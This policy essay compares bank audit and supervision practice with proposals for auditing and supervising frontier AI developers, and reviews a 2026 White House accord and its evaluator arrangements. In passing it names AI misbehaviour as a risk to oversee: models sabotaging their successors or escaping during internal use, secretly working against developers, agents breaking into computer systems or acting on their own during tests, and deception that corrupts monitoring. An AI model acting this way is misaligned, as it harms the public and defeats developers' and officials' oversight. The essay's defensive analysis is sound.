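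The British duty also depends on legal requirements and licence conditions, so a government that has set neither for AI developers would need another way to define what triggers a report. The Basel Committee's test is whether a matter would be likely, on its own, to require the regulator to investigate. An AI law could name some such matters, such as the theft of model weights, a false statement to the government about a model's test results, or the release of a model without the protections the developer promised in its safety framework. The law would also have to name the official who receives the report.

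A commissioned review can produce the most detail, and it answers the government's own question. But somebody has to suspect a problem first, and the work takes time. Price Waterhouse needed about three months for its 1991 report on BCCI, even though it had known the bank for years. The firm under review has to cooperate, but its answers may not be candid, because its lawyers will prepare them carefully. The FCA warns that even a review it commissions only to diagnose a problem can lead to an investigation or enforcement.

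An auditor's duty to report and a regulator's power to commission a review work best together, because the auditor's report gives officials a reason to investigate and a question to answer. The Bank of England had a weak version of both in 1990, but after it received the auditor's warning it waited a year to commission the review. Section 342 requires auditors to report but does not specify what the regulator must do next, so officials under an AI law that copied it could repeat Barnes's mistake. Requiring officials to record every such report and show it to a second senior person would take little work and would probably have helped in 1990.

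The Basel Committee tells supervisors and auditors not to substitute each other's work for their own, whichever channel they use to communicate. Bingham made a similar criticism of the Bank of England.

### Obstacles to sharing findings about AI

Banks and their regulators have had decades to work out how to handle each other's confidential information. Overseeing frontier AI developers raises some of the same difficulties and a few new ones.

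The most familiar risk of sharing information is that trade secrets will leak. An audit file might describe a developer's training methods, unreleased models and safeguard designs. The law usually protects such information through a duty of confidence. The FCA's *Rights and duties of auditors* explains that in Britain this duty binds regulators and the auditors who receive information from them. In the United States, a federal employee who discloses a trade secret without authority commits a crime. Such laws deter deliberate leaks, but they are less useful against an auditor who works for two rivals or an official who later joins one, since both can use what they have learned without copying a document. Banning moves between such jobs for a year or two would help, though it would also make scarce specialists harder to recruit. Somebody other than the developer should also decide what counts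 as a secret, because developers will tend to claim that embarrassing findings are secret.

Theft by hackers or foreign governments could do more damage than a leak to a competitor, and Wills wants supervisors to have strong protection against both. Auditors and examiners could work on the developer's own machines and take away only their conclusions, which avoids creating another copy of the weights. But the developer could then watch what they open, and would control the equipment that produces their evidence. They would need to bring their own tests and choose without notice which logs to read.

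The proposal in *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) would reduce the number of outsiders who handle the most sensitive material. The paper compares nine auditing systems, mostly American, and finds that public bodies tended to do more of the work themselves where the information was sensitive, the rules were costly to check and failures could badly harm third parties. In aviation, for instance, officials help to design the checks, collect evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials oversee the auditors. The paper therefore recommends that government staff take a direct part in tests that need access to a model's internals, and that private firms do most audits of governance and security under public oversight.

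The study describes how these systems divide the work but does not measure which division works best. Its proposal also fits the problem of theft imperfectly, because private firms would do much of the security auditing and would learn where a developer's defences are weak, which is information a thief would want. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for AI auditing. CAISI could not pay for that many on its present budget.

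If government officials test whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a military network, they may classify the results, and an auditor without a security clearance cannot read them. Officials could clear a few auditors and give everyone else an unclassified summary. A summary that gives only a passing result is nearly useless to an auditor, who needs to know what the officials tested and how close the model came to failing. A cleared auditor can learn this but cannot explain it to directors who lack clearance. At least one director would therefore need clearance too, and the summary for the others would have to include what the company must change, even if it left out the reasons.

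Legal privilege is a more technical obstacle. A company can normally refuse to show a court its confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. If it gives them to an outsider, including the government, most American courts hold that it has given up the privilege, so anyone who sues the company can demand them too. A developer whose lawyers investigated a serious incident would hesitate to hand over their report. Congress solved this for banks in 2006 with a law that lets them give privileged documents to their supervisors without losing the privilege against anyone else.

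A similar law for AI would remove a real reason for withholding information. It would not protect documents the developer gives to a private auditor unless Congress extended it to auditors. Its benefit would also be limited, because the privilege covers legal advice and not the underlying facts. An access log does not become privileged when a lawyer reads it, and an auditor or examiner can usually work from the log.

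Antitrust law limits what rival developers can tell each other. If an auditor finds a way around one company's safeguards, the others may have the same flaw and would benefit from hearing about it. But if the companies swap test results for unreleased models, they may also reveal their launch plans, and an agreement to delay those launches could be illegal. In 2015 Congress created a temporary antitrust exemption for companies that exchange information about cyber threats, and it could create a similar one for information about dangerous flaws in AI models. This would cover warnings fairly well, but an agreement to hold back a product would need its own exemption or a government order.

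Banking supervisors often avoid the problem by acting as intermediaries between competitors. The Basel Committee recommends that supervisors and audit firms meet regularly to discuss industry-wide risks. An AI supervisor could similarly collect findings from each developer's auditor and warn the other developers without naming the source. But there are only about five leading American developers, so the others might well guess whose model it was. The warning should therefore describe the flaw and leave out the test scores.

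Finally, documents that reach a government agency may become public. The American Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records. It exempts confidential commercial information and, separately, bank examination reports. No such exemption exists for AI developers, so an agency would have to justify withholding their audit reports under the general exemptions, document by document, and perhaps defend its decision in court. State public-records laws vary. Congress could extend the banking exemption to AI, which would probably make developers more candid.

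BCCI is a reason to be careful with such an exemption. In July 1991 an MP asked the chancellor to publish a Price Waterhouse report from the previous September. The chancellor refused, saying that the Banking Act prevented disclosure except in exceptional circumstances (Hansard, 1991). The same secrecy had kept depositors from learning how much trouble BCCI was in, and some went on using it for more than a year after the Bank of England had been warned. It also hid the Bank of England's mistakes until Bingham described them.

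An AI exemption could therefore protect technical details and live investigations, but let the public see how many warnings officials received and how long they took to act. It could also require an independent inquiry after a serious failure. The government published the full text of Bingham's report and withheld only the appendices, so this much openness is possible even when the evidence is confidential.

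## Research designs for overseeing frontier developers

Rules like the British ones are written for companies that already have an auditor and a supervisor. Frontier developers are only now hiring auditors to check their safety practices, and American law gives them no supervisor, so researchers have had to design both roles. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) called for safety standards and for developers to register with regulators and report to them. A year later, Stein and colleagues asked which checks officials should carry out themselves and which they can leave to private firms, the question that underlies the two-layer designs. Wills has since worked out the government's role in more detail, and Brundage and colleagues have done the same for the auditors' role.

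### Private audits at four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous check by outsiders who have deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditors verify the developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its systems and practices with the relevant standards. The definition covers companies whose models are at most a year behind the best, and mainly concerns models whose weights the company does not release. Almost 50 people put their names to the paper, though they do not necessarily all agree with every claim in it. Several work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would have more work if developers had to hire auditors.

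The audit would cover four kinds of risk. Outsiders might misuse a model, for example to attack a computer network or develop a weapon. A system might cause unintended harm, such as by deleting critical files. Attackers might steal or tamper with the model's weights or customers' data. The last category, "emergent social phenomena", covers harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

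The paper compared this list with the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a collection of AI failures. The list covered all of them except cases that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did not cause very serious harm. This is a weak test, because the database can only contain harms that have already happened. The list also leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills they no longer practise.

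That scope is one of the paper's eight design principles. The others require auditors to look at the whole company, state how much assurance they offer, have deep but secure access, keep their conclusions up to date, be independent experts, follow a rigorous process and report clearly.

Examining the whole company affects the design most, because a finding can be true of what the auditor examined and still mislead people about the company. The auditor may test the flagship product while staff use a riskier model internally. The company may relax a filter the week after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests as a chatbot may behave differently as an agent using many tools over a long task. A company can also protect its model weights badly even if it protects its public service well.

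The auditor therefore has to examine the models, the company's governance and its computing hardware. Hardware matters because a company that cannot account for the use of its chips may have trained a model the auditor does not know about. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who want the law to regulate companies rather than models, co-wrote the paper.

How much the auditor can rule out depends on time and access. The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

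| Level | Time | What the auditor can see | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system from the outside, and a few internal documents | Hidden models, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the models' inner workings, samples of logs, decision records, staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
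| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models inside and out, all relevant staff and decisions, continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Permanent | Tamper-evident records of computing, short-notice inspections, several separate audit teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

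An auditor could report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

Suppose a developer says it tests every model for hacking ability and holds back any that fail. At AAL-1, the auditor runs its own tests on one model for a few weeks and reports that it found no dangerous ability. It takes the developer's word for most of the rest. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the developer's tests, checks that the model on sale is the one it examined, and reads the records of the decision to release it. These checks can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but the auditor still assumes the developer is not trying to deceive it.

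An AAL-3 auditor stays for years, can look into anything and tracks the company's computing power, so the company would struggle to hide a large training run. AAL-4 adds checks on the hardware and might satisfy a rival government that had signed an AI treaty.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be practicable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if large investments began soon, but they called both dates uncertain. So for now, even a good audit depends on the company's honesty. An auditor can draw an adverse conclusion if the company refuses access without good reason, but not if the auditor doesn't know the records exist.

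More access also improves the tests themselves only to a limited extent. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, says it is very hard to know whether results mean much outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, also an author of the audit paper, adds that evaluations become less accurate when they move from single models to systems of several agents. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) similarly reports that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. An AAL-3 auditor who was very sure that a company had run its tests honestly could therefore be much less sure that the model was safe.

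The paper proposes a limited role for governments in individual audits. Public bodies that did not receive the full report could see a lightly redacted one. At AAL-3, an oversight body would receive unredacted reports and could inspect the audit. AAL-4 would probably need government involvement, partly because some of the information bears on national security. The paper also recommends that policymakers create a non-profit body, much like the PCAOB, to oversee auditors. A government would have to approve its standards, and several governments could appoint and remove its board members so that no single government controlled it.

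Legislators would make the larger decisions: whether to require audits, for which companies, at what level and against which safety standards. Brundage and colleagues would start by having governments require an audit before buying AI for uses such as health care and defence. Insurers and business customers might demand audits too. But Brundage and colleagues admit that some developers sell little or nothing to any of these buyers.

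Brundage has founded a non-profit, AVERI, to promote such audits. He led policy research at OpenAI for seven years, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* (2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage explains that AVERI plans some pilot audits but does not aim to become the industry's auditor.

### Supervisors with discretion

Wills favours supervision because officials do not yet know enough about AI risks to write good detailed rules. In his full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), he accepts supervision of an industry only where no other kind of regulation would work, the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve that goal.

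Wills argues that frontier AI meets this test. Showing that nothing else would work is the hardest part, because nobody has tried compulsory audits of frontier developers for long enough to know whether they fail.

Under his scheme, a developer that wanted to train a model above the computing threshold would send officials regular reports on its activities, safety measures and test results, and officials could ask for more about anything that worried them. At first, officials might mainly pass good practices from one developer to another, and reserve delays and revoked licences for serious risks. Developers would still have reason to follow informal advice, because training without supervision would be illegal and a developer that ignored the advice could lose permission to train its next model.

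Brundage and colleagues prefer to define frontier developers by what their models can do, since capabilities indicate risk better than computing power does. But a ban on training needs a threshold officials can measure beforehand, and nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists.

Supervisors would also learn about things that product checks miss, such as an unannounced jump in ability or how the company's staff use AI in their own work. Wills suggests that supervisors could then stagger releases so that institutions critical to public safety have time to prepare.

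A more intensive form, dedicated continuous supervision, assigns a team of officials to each developer, as the Federal Reserve does with the biggest banks. Automated feeds and frequent reports would cover routine matters. Officials would meet directors and engineers regularly and sometimes investigate one subject in depth, perhaps by repeating a safety test that had a surprising result. They would want most of the evidence that the company's safety staff rely on, including versions of the models without safeguards and logs of the models' outputs. They would seldom need the training algorithms, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

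The team would not need to be stationed permanently at the company, because officials can read most of an AI developer's records remotely and visit when they need to examine the weights. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission posts resident inspectors at American power plants because they have to watch physical equipment.

One reason to assign a permanent oversight team to a frontier developer is that serious harm could occur between scheduled inspections. Developers tend to concentrate their safety tests around releases, but the gravest danger may come earlier, when a company starts using a new model for its own AI research. The model could sabotage its successors or escape, or a thief could copy it, before the next inspection. Frontier developers are also complicated, and a permanent team learns whom to ask, while a visiting inspector sees mostly what the company has prepared. Companies can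 also game fixed reports once they know what the reports must contain.

Teams like this are expensive, and American regulators use them mainly in banking and nuclear power. Regulators would need few of them for AI, because only three to six American companies work at the frontier. By comparison, the country has 54 nuclear plants, and the Federal Reserve gave its closest attention to eight banks. Industry fees could pay for the teams, as they commonly do in finance. If frontier models became much cheaper to build, officials would have to reserve full teams for the riskiest companies.

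The fact that governments supervise banks and nuclear plants this closely does not prove that such supervision works. Public fear of nuclear accidents may explain why plants have resident inspectors just as well as a cost-benefit calculation does. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners knew a good deal about the bank and still acted too late.

### Which tests belong to the government

Even with every power Wills proposes, officials would have to decide which tests to run themselves. Stein and colleagues suggest a three-step procedure. Officials first ask how critical a check is. A check is more critical when the potential harm is severe, the risk is poorly understood, the evidence is sensitive or the claims are costly to verify. Officials then ask who has, or could efficiently build, the skills, staff and access to do the work, which depends partly on how many checks the industry needs. Finally,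 they choose the type of auditor that fits: a public body, an expert the government appoints, a firm the company selects, or the company's own staff.

The study therefore recommends a direct role for government in testing a model's inner workings. For example, it might test how far a model could help someone make a biological weapon if its safeguards failed. Private firms would audit governance and most security, and would run standard sets of test questions, which need little more access than a customer has. The government would accredit these firms and penalise poor work.

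For the sensitive tests, Stein and colleagues imagine teams of officials, outside experts and senior people from the developer. The developer's staff know the model best, but they should not help judge the results.

The study scored the auditing systems behind these criteria with rough measures, such as the number of Google News results for public concern and salaries for how rare the necessary skills were. In nuclear cybersecurity, where a failure could be catastrophic and much of the information is restricted, officials judge the evidence themselves and collect it alongside the plants' own staff. Company accounts are less sensitive and far more numerous, so private firms do most of that auditing.

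The estimate that government would need hundreds of staff is even rougher. Stein and colleagues scaled the number of officials who audit comparable industries to the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024, which they put at $25 billion. They assumed that a single threat might need up to a dozen people to gather evidence. They acknowledge that an industry's size need not match its demand for audits, so newer revenue figures would not make the estimate much more reliable. The mix of skills may be a better guide. Technical specialists make up more than 70% of the auditing teams at the Food and Drug Administration, which directly examines complex products such as medical devices.

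The balance between government examination and private audit can also change over time. In several industries, including aviation, officials learned from their access to companies and wrote more standard guidelines, and private auditors later took over some of the checks. An AI regulator could likewise hand particular tests to private auditors as those tests became routine.

Since 2024, private auditing has gained more political support than government examination. In September 2026, six AI companies promised the White House they would work with outside auditors or evaluators. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* (2026) points out that the accord names no federal agency to supervise them. The companies have agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). *The Frontier Act*, a bill in Congress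 from Rep. Trahan's office, would have government-licensed private bodies assess very large developers.

Stein and colleagues expected governance audits to be relatively straightforward because other industries already do them, but Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessors of AI still gave governance comparatively little attention at the end of 2025.

### Capture and other objections

Capture threatens supervision more than it threatens most kinds of regulation, because an official who has wide discretion and works largely in secret can go easy on a company without anyone noticing. The official may do so in the hope of a better-paid job there. Capture can also be cultural, when officials who spend years among a company's staff come to share their view of what is reasonable. Both kinds seem likely at frontier developers, which pay very well and employ many of the people officials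 would most like to learn from.

"Capture" originally described regulators who protect established firms from competition. That could happen in AI if supervisors came to treat the leading developers' methods as the only safe ones.

Regulators can move supervisors to another company at least every five years, keep them out of the company's offices and make them wait several years before taking a job there. They can also ask another agency to review the supervisors' work, or appoint someone to argue the opposite case. Some of these remedies undo the benefits of a dedicated team. Supervisors who rotate take their knowledge of the company with them, and a long wait before they can work there would put off specialists, who are already scarce.

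Examining all the developers on one subject at the same time would cost less. A team that has seen how five developers protect their model weights can tell when one of them does it badly, even if that developer's explanation sounds convincing. Bank supervisors turned to such comparisons after the 2008 financial crisis, because they had watched individual banks closely and missed the risks that banks posed to one another.

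An outside auditor gives some protection when a developer has captured government officials, as long as the developer has not captured the auditor too. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone who directly owns shares in a developer from leading its audit. They would also give people from outside the AI and auditing industries significant representation on the board that oversees auditors.

Wills accepts that discretion can also produce arbitrary or biased decisions and leave companies unsure how to comply. The United States already has a version of this problem. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the federal government's "voluntary" framework for frontier models is in practice a licensing system. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, the blogger Zvi would welcome government review of the leading developers' biggest models if it followed formal procedures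 that were hard to abuse. He fears that officials will instead decide case by case, perhaps for political reasons.

Wills's supervisors would at least act under a statute, but it would restrain them very little if it let them delay a release for any safety reason. The statute should also require them to give written reasons and let the company appeal quickly.

Wills hopes that public service and the chance to make important decisions will attract people the government cannot otherwise afford. This might bring in a few dozen specialists, but it seems less likely to attract the hundreds that Stein and colleagues have in mind. They suggest that the government keep a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies to call on when work increases. Brundage and colleagues point out that bodies such as the PCAOB can pay more than the government does. They want such a body to oversee auditors,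 but Congress could set up an AI examiner in the same way.

Fees from developers would cover most of the cost. At $200,000 each, 300 examiners would cost $60 million a year. That is six times CAISI's budget, but only $12 million for each of five developers. The most thorough audits might add several million dollars a year, although Brundage and colleagues stress that their prices are very uncertain. Developers would probably complain more about the demands on their engineers' time than about the money.

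Evasion is harder to deal with. Financial firms forbid staff to discuss work on personal messaging services so that supervisors can read what they write, but staff can still talk in person. Supporters of supervision can reply that a dishonest company could fool any other kind of regulator more easily, and that officials who suspect it of hiding something can investigate further. This is a good reason to prefer supervision to fixed reports, but it doesn't show that supervisors would catch a company determined to deceive them.

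The techniques that Brundage and colleagues propose for high-level audits would help. Records of computing power and random samples of logs do not depend on what managers choose to mention, and rewards for whistleblowers give employees a reason to report problems.

### Which layer should lead

Brundage and colleagues would have private auditors lead, while Wills would give officials the final say over risky releases. Stein and colleagues would let the choice between auditors and officials depend on the test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) leans towards government. It suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, officials could assess them faster and more independently than a private market, which would first have to be built.

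The small number of developers makes government examination more affordable, but it also makes private auditors more dependent on their clients. In finance, a common benchmark is that no client should provide more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a firm specialising in frontier AI might find that difficult, and suggest that the limit may need to be higher. A higher limit would be easier to meet, but it would not reduce the auditor's incentive to please the client.

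However, government leadership accomplishes little without enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a proposal for CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release. Under that proposal, CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the evaluation missed its deadline. A short-staffed agency would therefore have to test models without the power to act on the results.

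The three designs could work together. A law could bar companies from training the largest models unless they accepted supervision and had an AAL-2 audit every year. The auditor would cover governance, security and routine tests, and send its full report to the board and the supervisor at the same time. A dedicated team of officials would read the report, repeat some of the auditor's tests and run the most sensitive ones itself. A body like the PCAOB would inspect the auditor's files.

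Suppose the auditor found that managers had released a model before anyone finished testing whether it could help make a biological weapon. The auditor alone could do little more than report this, but officials could demand the managers' emails, finish the tests and hold back the next model until the company had changed its procedures.

An AAL-2 auditor has to assume that the company is not deceiving it. Legal powers would also make that assumption safer if a company that lied could lose its licence.

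If the government could afford only a few dozen officials, private auditors would have to do most of the oversight, as Brundage and colleagues propose. Officials should still run the weapons tests themselves and keep the right to repeat any other test. Giving up that right would save little money, and the government would have to take the auditors' results on trust.

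## The White House accord: audits reported to company boards

In the United States, the federal government already has to take private audits of AI developers largely on trust. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The auditors will report to a committee of the company's board, and no rule entitles the government to see their findings. Federal officials held back several models in the summer, but under other powers.

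### What the companies signed

Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which mainly makes the chips the others use. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos came to the White House that day but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

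The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the text. Each company promises four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do, and whether they behave as the company wants, during training and use. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into computer systems.
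2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

A bank's audit committee would recognise this structure. But the auditor checks only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Suppose a developer's monitoring system reviews one in a hundred of its AI agents' actions. An auditor could confirm that the system does this reliably without assessing whether one in a hundred is enough.

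The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but National Law Review notes that it creates no penalties or government certification. Its signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law "over time".

Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* finds that the companies had already offered most of what is in the four promises. It focuses more on their agreement to meet regularly and set safety standards. Amodei had said that developers would need a narrow antitrust waiver to discuss slowing down together, and a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. The accord could matter more than the audits if it works as that waiver, but this seems doubtful. The president's signature may reassure the companies that federal prosecutors will leave them alone, but it does not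 stop private plaintiffs from suing.

### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when members of a White House task force met the six companies. SpaceX, which owns xAI, attended in its place. Stan lists what they agreed:

| What each company should have | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Its own staff team watching over model safety | December 2026 |
| An outside auditor under contract | December 2026 |
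| A public plan and timetable for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Minimum internal standards for those controls | January 2027 |
| A meeting of the independent board committee on compliance (an aim only) | January 2027 |

The last promise is the weakest. In the White House statement that CNA (2026) quotes, the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet.

The order of the dates is also a problem, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to use. The company will write those standards itself. The auditor has no deadline, so the board committees that meet in January will probably have to rely on what the internal team tells them.

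The accord also does not define who may act as an auditor. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) warns that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality, and that an auditor might review controls it helped to design. Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter qualifications, but National Law Review found the same gap. American bank auditors, by contrast, must meet independence rules, and a public inspector can examine their files.

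The companies don't have to publish the audit reports or send them to any agency, whereas listed American banks must do both with their auditors' opinions. So a frontier developer could receive a damning report and tell the public only that an independent auditor had assessed its controls.

### The first evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI both announced evaluators before the deadline and linked them to the accord. The two companies' terms differ considerably.

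Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company has begun giving a team from METR the kind of access its own employees have. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and says evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training. Its primary audience is OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI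 pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so it looks more like a technical adviser than an auditor.

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security reasons or to protect intellectual property, and it chooses which employees Apollo may interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If any other employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

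Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI has plausibly met the accord but not the promise of employee-like access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September. If so, a company can satisfy the accord while choosing much of what its evaluators see and whom they meet. The restriction on interviews seems especially harmful, because asking an employee who knows about a problem is often the quickest way to find it.

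Giving auditors more access doesn't guarantee that outsiders can check the result. In November METR published a separate report, which found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that METR had complete independence to reach its conclusions but that the company had "redacted a lot". McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other developers go faster. That may well be right, but it is a reason to show the full report to a government official with a duty of secrecy, and the accord doesn't provide for one.

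### What federal officials can do

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that later negotiated the December dates. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael of the Defense Department and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The four report to the president and his chief of staff, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI*.

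The task force has 120 days to recommend what the government should do. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the period began when the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, so it should end on 12 February 2027. In the meantime, the president's science advisers will write a report on AI risks. Clayton and the national cyber director lead a working group on the accord, and Michael is designing a system for developers to warn the government of breaches and other incidents.

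The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but Stan (2026) pointed out in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that they had made no new rules. Clayton has since said that the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat". As a reason to consider mandatory incident reports, he cited visa applications that Anthropic's agents had submitted to the State Department during tests, according to MeriTalk (2026).

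Kupor has come closest to proposing two layers of oversight. In an interview on 12 October, he suggested that independent auditors could report to corporate boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and enforce the law. "We're not just going to sit around and wait" for companies to report on themselves, he said, according to MeriTalk. But to verify an audit, officials must be able to read it and examine the evidence behind it, and the December commitments don't give them the right to do either.

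Enforcement would rest on existing law. Clayton expects the Justice Department or the FTC to bring any cases, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, and Kupor has also mentioned the Securities and Exchange Commission. Legal experts told The News International (*Scott Kupor reveals how the 'Super Intelligence' task force will push AI*) that enforcing these laws will be difficult because legislators did not write product-liability and anti-hacking laws with AI models in mind. For example, the main federal anti-hacking statute generally punishes intentional intrusions, but a developer whose agent breaks into a computer on its own may not have intended it.

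The FTC has a more promising route because it can act against companies that deceive the public, and it has often done so when a company broke its privacy promises. A signatory that advertised an independent audit and never had one might face a similar case. The FTC can also order companies to answer detailed questions without first suspecting an offence, as it did in 2025 with companies that offer companion chatbots. Ferguson could probably use that power to ask for the audit reports, but it would not let officials sit in on a developer's meetings or stop a release.

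The government's power over releases developed separately. In August, officials presented the leading companies with the voluntary pre-release testing scheme that Trump had ordered in June, but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of its contents, citing people familiar with it. Developers may submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days, and several officials review it together. The scheme reportedly covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a risk to national security, but defines neither term. It seems to exclude models whose weights anyone can download.

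During the review, the developer's own employees would reportedly have limited access to the model, so the company could not use it freely even for internal research. This restriction would last only 30 days, and the company could already have been using the model for months by then.

Officials had acted more forcefully while they were still writing the scheme. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Later in June the White House told OpenAI to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6. Altman told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview period, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (2026).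 In both cases officials were worried about the models' ability to attack computer systems.

By early December, officials had used some of these powers and only discussed others:

| Power | Status | Could a developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on a model | Used against Anthropic in June | No, except by challenging them in court |
| Request to delay a release | Used with OpenAI in June | Perhaps, but OpenAI complied |
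| Tests before release | Voluntary scheme agreed in August | Yes |
| Checks on compliance with the accord | Suggested by Kupor in October | Yes, under the accord |
| Compulsory incident reports | Under consideration | Yes, until a law or rule requires them |

The government can therefore take a model off the market within days, but it has no regular way to learn whether a developer's internal controls work, because it tests only the models. Officials also lack milder measures for an ordinary bad finding, such as the private warning and deadline a bank examiner can start with. Export controls are too blunt for a developer that is six weeks behind on fixing its access logs, and they also hurt customers. The legal-technology company Legion sued the government over the restrictions on Anthropic's models.

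### Whether owners have enough to lose

Because the auditors report to boards, the accord's effect depends heavily on what directors do when an audit finds problems. Directors answer mainly to shareholders, who can lose no more than they invested, while the public's losses have no such limit.

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could gain $20 billion by releasing a model now instead of spending six more months on safety. Its auditor reports a 1% chance that an early release will cause $5 trillion of damage and bankrupt the company. Shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, so their expected loss is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. A board that cared only about shareholders would release the model, because the gain exceeds that loss. But the expected damage to everyone is $50 billion, more than twice the gain.

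With these invented figures, shareholders should object only if the chance of disaster exceeds 2%, while society should object above 0.4%. If the chance is between the two, even a perfectly accurate audit report gives the board no financial reason to stop. Lawsuits and insurance don't eliminate this difference, because a bankrupt company can't pay for the rest of the damage.

Owners bear much of the cost of smaller failures. If a thief copies a developer's weights, the company loses its most valuable asset. If its agents break into a customer's network, it may lose the customer and face a lawsuit. A board therefore has good reason to act on findings about failures of this size, which will probably be most of the findings. Large pension and index funds may also worry about bigger risks, since they own shares in the rest of the economy, but they can press a board to act only if they have enough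 voting power.

Those votes will have very little influence at Anthropic. The company filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, and Fortune described its share structure in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic shares. A single share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The seven co-founders hold that share through a company of their own, and their control ends only when fewer than three of them have remained in that company for 90 days.

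If Anthropic's directors ignored an auditor, public shareholders who learned of it could sell their shares or perhaps sue, but they couldn't replace the board. "Reporting to the owners" would therefore mean reporting to directors the trustees and founders can keep in place.

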